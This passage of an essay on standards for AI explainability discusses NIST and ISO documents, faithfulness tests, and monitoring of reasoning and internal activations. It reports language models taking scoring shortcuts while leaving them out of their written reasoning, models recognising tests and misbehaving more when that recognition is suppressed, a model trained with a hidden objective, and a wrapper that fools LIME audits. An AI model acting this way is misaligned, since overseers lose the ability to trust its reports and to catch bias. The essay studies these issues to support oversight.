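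Faithful explanations don't always help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Some participants could see exactly how the model calculated each price. They were better at predicting the model's output when it used only a few facts about each apartment, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

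The vocabulary is also inconsistent. In 2024, NIST used "explainability" for information about how a system reaches its decisions and "interpretability" for helping people understand how to act on its output. AI companies mostly use "interpretability" for the study of a model's internal workings, which is closer to what NIST calls explainability. A standard that used either word without defining it would mean different things to different readers.

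### What the existing documents contain

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, propose that an explainable system should meet four principles:

- Explanation: it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
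- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

These principles separate usefulness from faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues warn that the two can conflict, since a detailed and accurate explanation may be of no use to a layperson. Their report surveys many ways to measure whether explanations are meaningful or accurate, but it doesn't choose among them or set a passing score. They left out measures of knowledge limits because they found so little work on them.

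*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) sorts explanation methods by audience, form and technique, and lists approaches that firms can use to comply with regulations. About two of its roughly 60 pages deal with evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations, and an annex discusses explanations that persuade people too well. But TS 6254 is only guidance, so it can't be used to fail a system.

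The definitions in the March 2025 draft also allow unfaithful explanations. ISO/IEC defined them so that an explanation could express either a rationale, which the system actually based its decision on, or a justification, which would be sufficient for the decision whether or not the system used it. If the CV tool rejected the woman for her career gap, an explanation could still cite a missing licence as a justification.

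The draft also defined "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This is measurable, but a highly accurate explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a provider says the tool rejects people who recently changed careers, and this rule predicts 95% of its decisions. The tool might actually be using career gaps, which many people who change careers also have.

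### Testing by removal

One common way to check an explanation is to remove the parts of the input it marks as important and see whether the output changes. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gradually deleted the pixels that an explanation method had marked as most important in an image and measured how much the classifier's score changed.

The CV tool's provider could run a similar check. Suppose an applicant scores 40 out of 100 and the explanation attributes the score to her lack of skills. If adding the skills to her CV raises the score to 42 but closing the career gap raises it to 65, the explanation is wrong.

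Methods can disagree, however, even about a model that everyone understands. Suppose a tool rejects anyone who has a career gap or a foreign degree, and an applicant has both. Removing either factor alone changes nothing, because the other still gets her rejected. The removal test therefore gives each factor an importance of zero, even though they are the only causes of the rejection.

SHAP, a widely used explanation method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the factors one at a time and averages each factor's effect over every possible order:

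| Order | Effect of the gap | Effect of the degree |
|---|---|---|
| Gap first, then degree | 1 | 0 |
| Degree first, then gap | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Removal shows whether changing one factor alone would have led to a favorable outcome for the applicant, while the Shapley value divides responsibility between the factors. A committee would therefore have to decide which of these it wants to measure before it could specify a test.

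Removing parts of an input also produces inputs that no real user would submit. An image classifier's confidence may drop on a half-blackened photograph simply because its training data contained none. Some researchers retrain the model on the altered images to avoid this, but then they are no longer testing the original model.

A dishonest provider could also exploit these odd inputs. LIME, another popular method, explains a decision by querying the model with altered copies of the input and fitting a simpler model to the outputs. Phillips and colleagues cite an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who wrapped a classifier in software that gave different outputs for such copies than for real inputs. The classifier could be biased on real cases while its explanations showed no sign of bias, so an auditor who relied on LIME would have approved it.

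### Image explanations that ignored the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues used a simpler check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) to test maps that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's learned values with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed too. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared the maps with those from normal training.

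Randomising the model's upper layers hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their maps did change. Some of the maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without learning anything.

This result is dated because it concerns image classifiers from before 2018. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues also criticised the test itself, arguing that randomising from the top down leaves enough of the network's behaviour intact to make comparisons between methods unreliable. A map can pass the test by depending on the model, yet highlight the wrong pixels. But the result still shows that experts had been judging explanations by eye and accepting some that were largely independent of what they were supposed to explain.

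### Written reasoning

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain the answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

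In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that only one of 426 explanations for answers swayed by such cues mentioned the cue. Models trained to reason at length did better, but still usually left the cue out. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

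One objection is that these hints were too easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but on a hard problem it may have to write out its steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor when the task required written reasoning. This is a good reason to keep reading what models write as they reason, but it weakens as they learn to solve harder problems without writing down the steps.

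Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details. The run was small and not part of any product.

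During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
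| Shortcuts it did not mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Counting only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about 10%, when the total had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less often. A single small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, but it shows that a developer can make written reasoning less faithful without intending to.

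Developers may also not know how much control a model has over what it writes. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody noticed this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying the computation directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The ambitious goal was to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour. A complete description would be the faithful explanation that standards lack. However, the website for Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* still states of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

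Two leading teams have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), saying it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

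Part of the reason is that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. But Lindsey also gives reasons why interpretability has become more urgent:

- Newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Anthropic needs to find out why its models misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on real people and systems.
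- It wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to predict how training will change a model.

Translating activations into words has been easier. Anthropic has trained Claude to describe its own activations in readable text, using natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, and here the compressed form is text. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains much of the information in the activations, but not that the model used that information to reach its answer. Tools that turn activations into text are becoming the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

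Researchers also lack an agreed way to compare these tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens" for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. It beat two earlier versions in their own evaluations, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. They released their code, so others can test the lens in other ways.

A standards committee may still benefit from the change of direction. It can judge a monitor by how much planted misbehaviour the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises, even if nobody knows whether the monitor's account of the computation is true. A performance-testing standard for monitors could therefore arrive well before one for explanations.

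### Could testing replace explanations?

NIST's idea that testing and transparency might bring similar benefits is largely right for the CV tool. Testing it with the paired CVs from the audit example would reveal the penalty for career gaps without an explanation from the tool, and employers could compare published results.

Providers can even use testing to explain a decision to an individual applicant. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The provider could rerun the applicant's CV without the gap and tell her whether the recommendation changed. In the example with the foreign degree, it would also have to rerun the CV with both factors changed together.

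Phillips and colleagues review research showing that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable too, yet courts and hospitals depend on them. A recruiter who rejects somebody for a career gap may sincerely believe the reason was a lack of skills. Employers tolerate this fault in recruiters, so banning a tool for it would be odd, although one tool can repeat the same hidden mistake across thousands of employers.

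But testers can check only the causes they think of. Few auditors would test a hiring tool with CVs that differ only in the applicant's hobbies, unless an explanation method had indicated that the tool was giving weight to netball. Even an unreliable explanation can be useful if it suggests a cause that someone then tests.

NIST's suggestion is weaker for frontier models, which may recognise a test and behave differently. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the Google DeepMind team's change of direction, cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Anthropic had found activity inside the model associated with recognising a test. When researchers suppressed this activity and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Ordinary testing would have missed that difference, so interpretability made the test more informative.

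### Building a check that a standard could use

Researchers first need more models whose mechanisms they already know. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the internal values of a network built like a language model. Researchers could build the rule "career gap or foreign degree" into such a network and see which explanation methods recover it. These networks are much tidier than trained ones, so there is little reason to trust a method that fails on them, and a method that succeeds still needs testing on messier networks.

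Models trained with a planted secret provide a more realistic test. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the model's internal activity or its training data. Because the successful teams had both, we can't tell from the exercise how much of their success came from interpretability. A repeat could give some teams only the internal activity and others only the data.

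*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, treats validating explanations as unfinished work. A useful step towards agreed faithfulness tests would be to run the main methods on the same models, chosen because their inner workings are already known, publish every disagreement and work out which question each method answers. Laboratories could also share a secret, regularly renewed set of hints to add to test questions, and report how often each model's written reasoning mentions the hints that changed its answers.

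Without waiting for those tests, a committee could require developers to disclose whether they rewarded or penalised anything in a model's written reasoning during training, including by accident. A buyer would then know when to give that reasoning less weight.

Researchers also need to test whether explanations improve decisions. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. A trial with the CV tool could randomly assign recruiters to see no explanation, a faithful one or a plausible but made-up one. The tool would have to be wrong in some of the cases, because otherwise recruiters could score well just by agreeing with it.

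Recruiters in the earlier example overruled a third of the recommendations to reject applicants with career gaps. A trial would need about 370 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point rise in that share, and more if each recruiter made several decisions. A large employer or a research agency could afford such a trial. If the invented explanation changed recruiters' decisions as much as the faithful one, a standard would have to require proof of faithfulness before providers could show any explanations.
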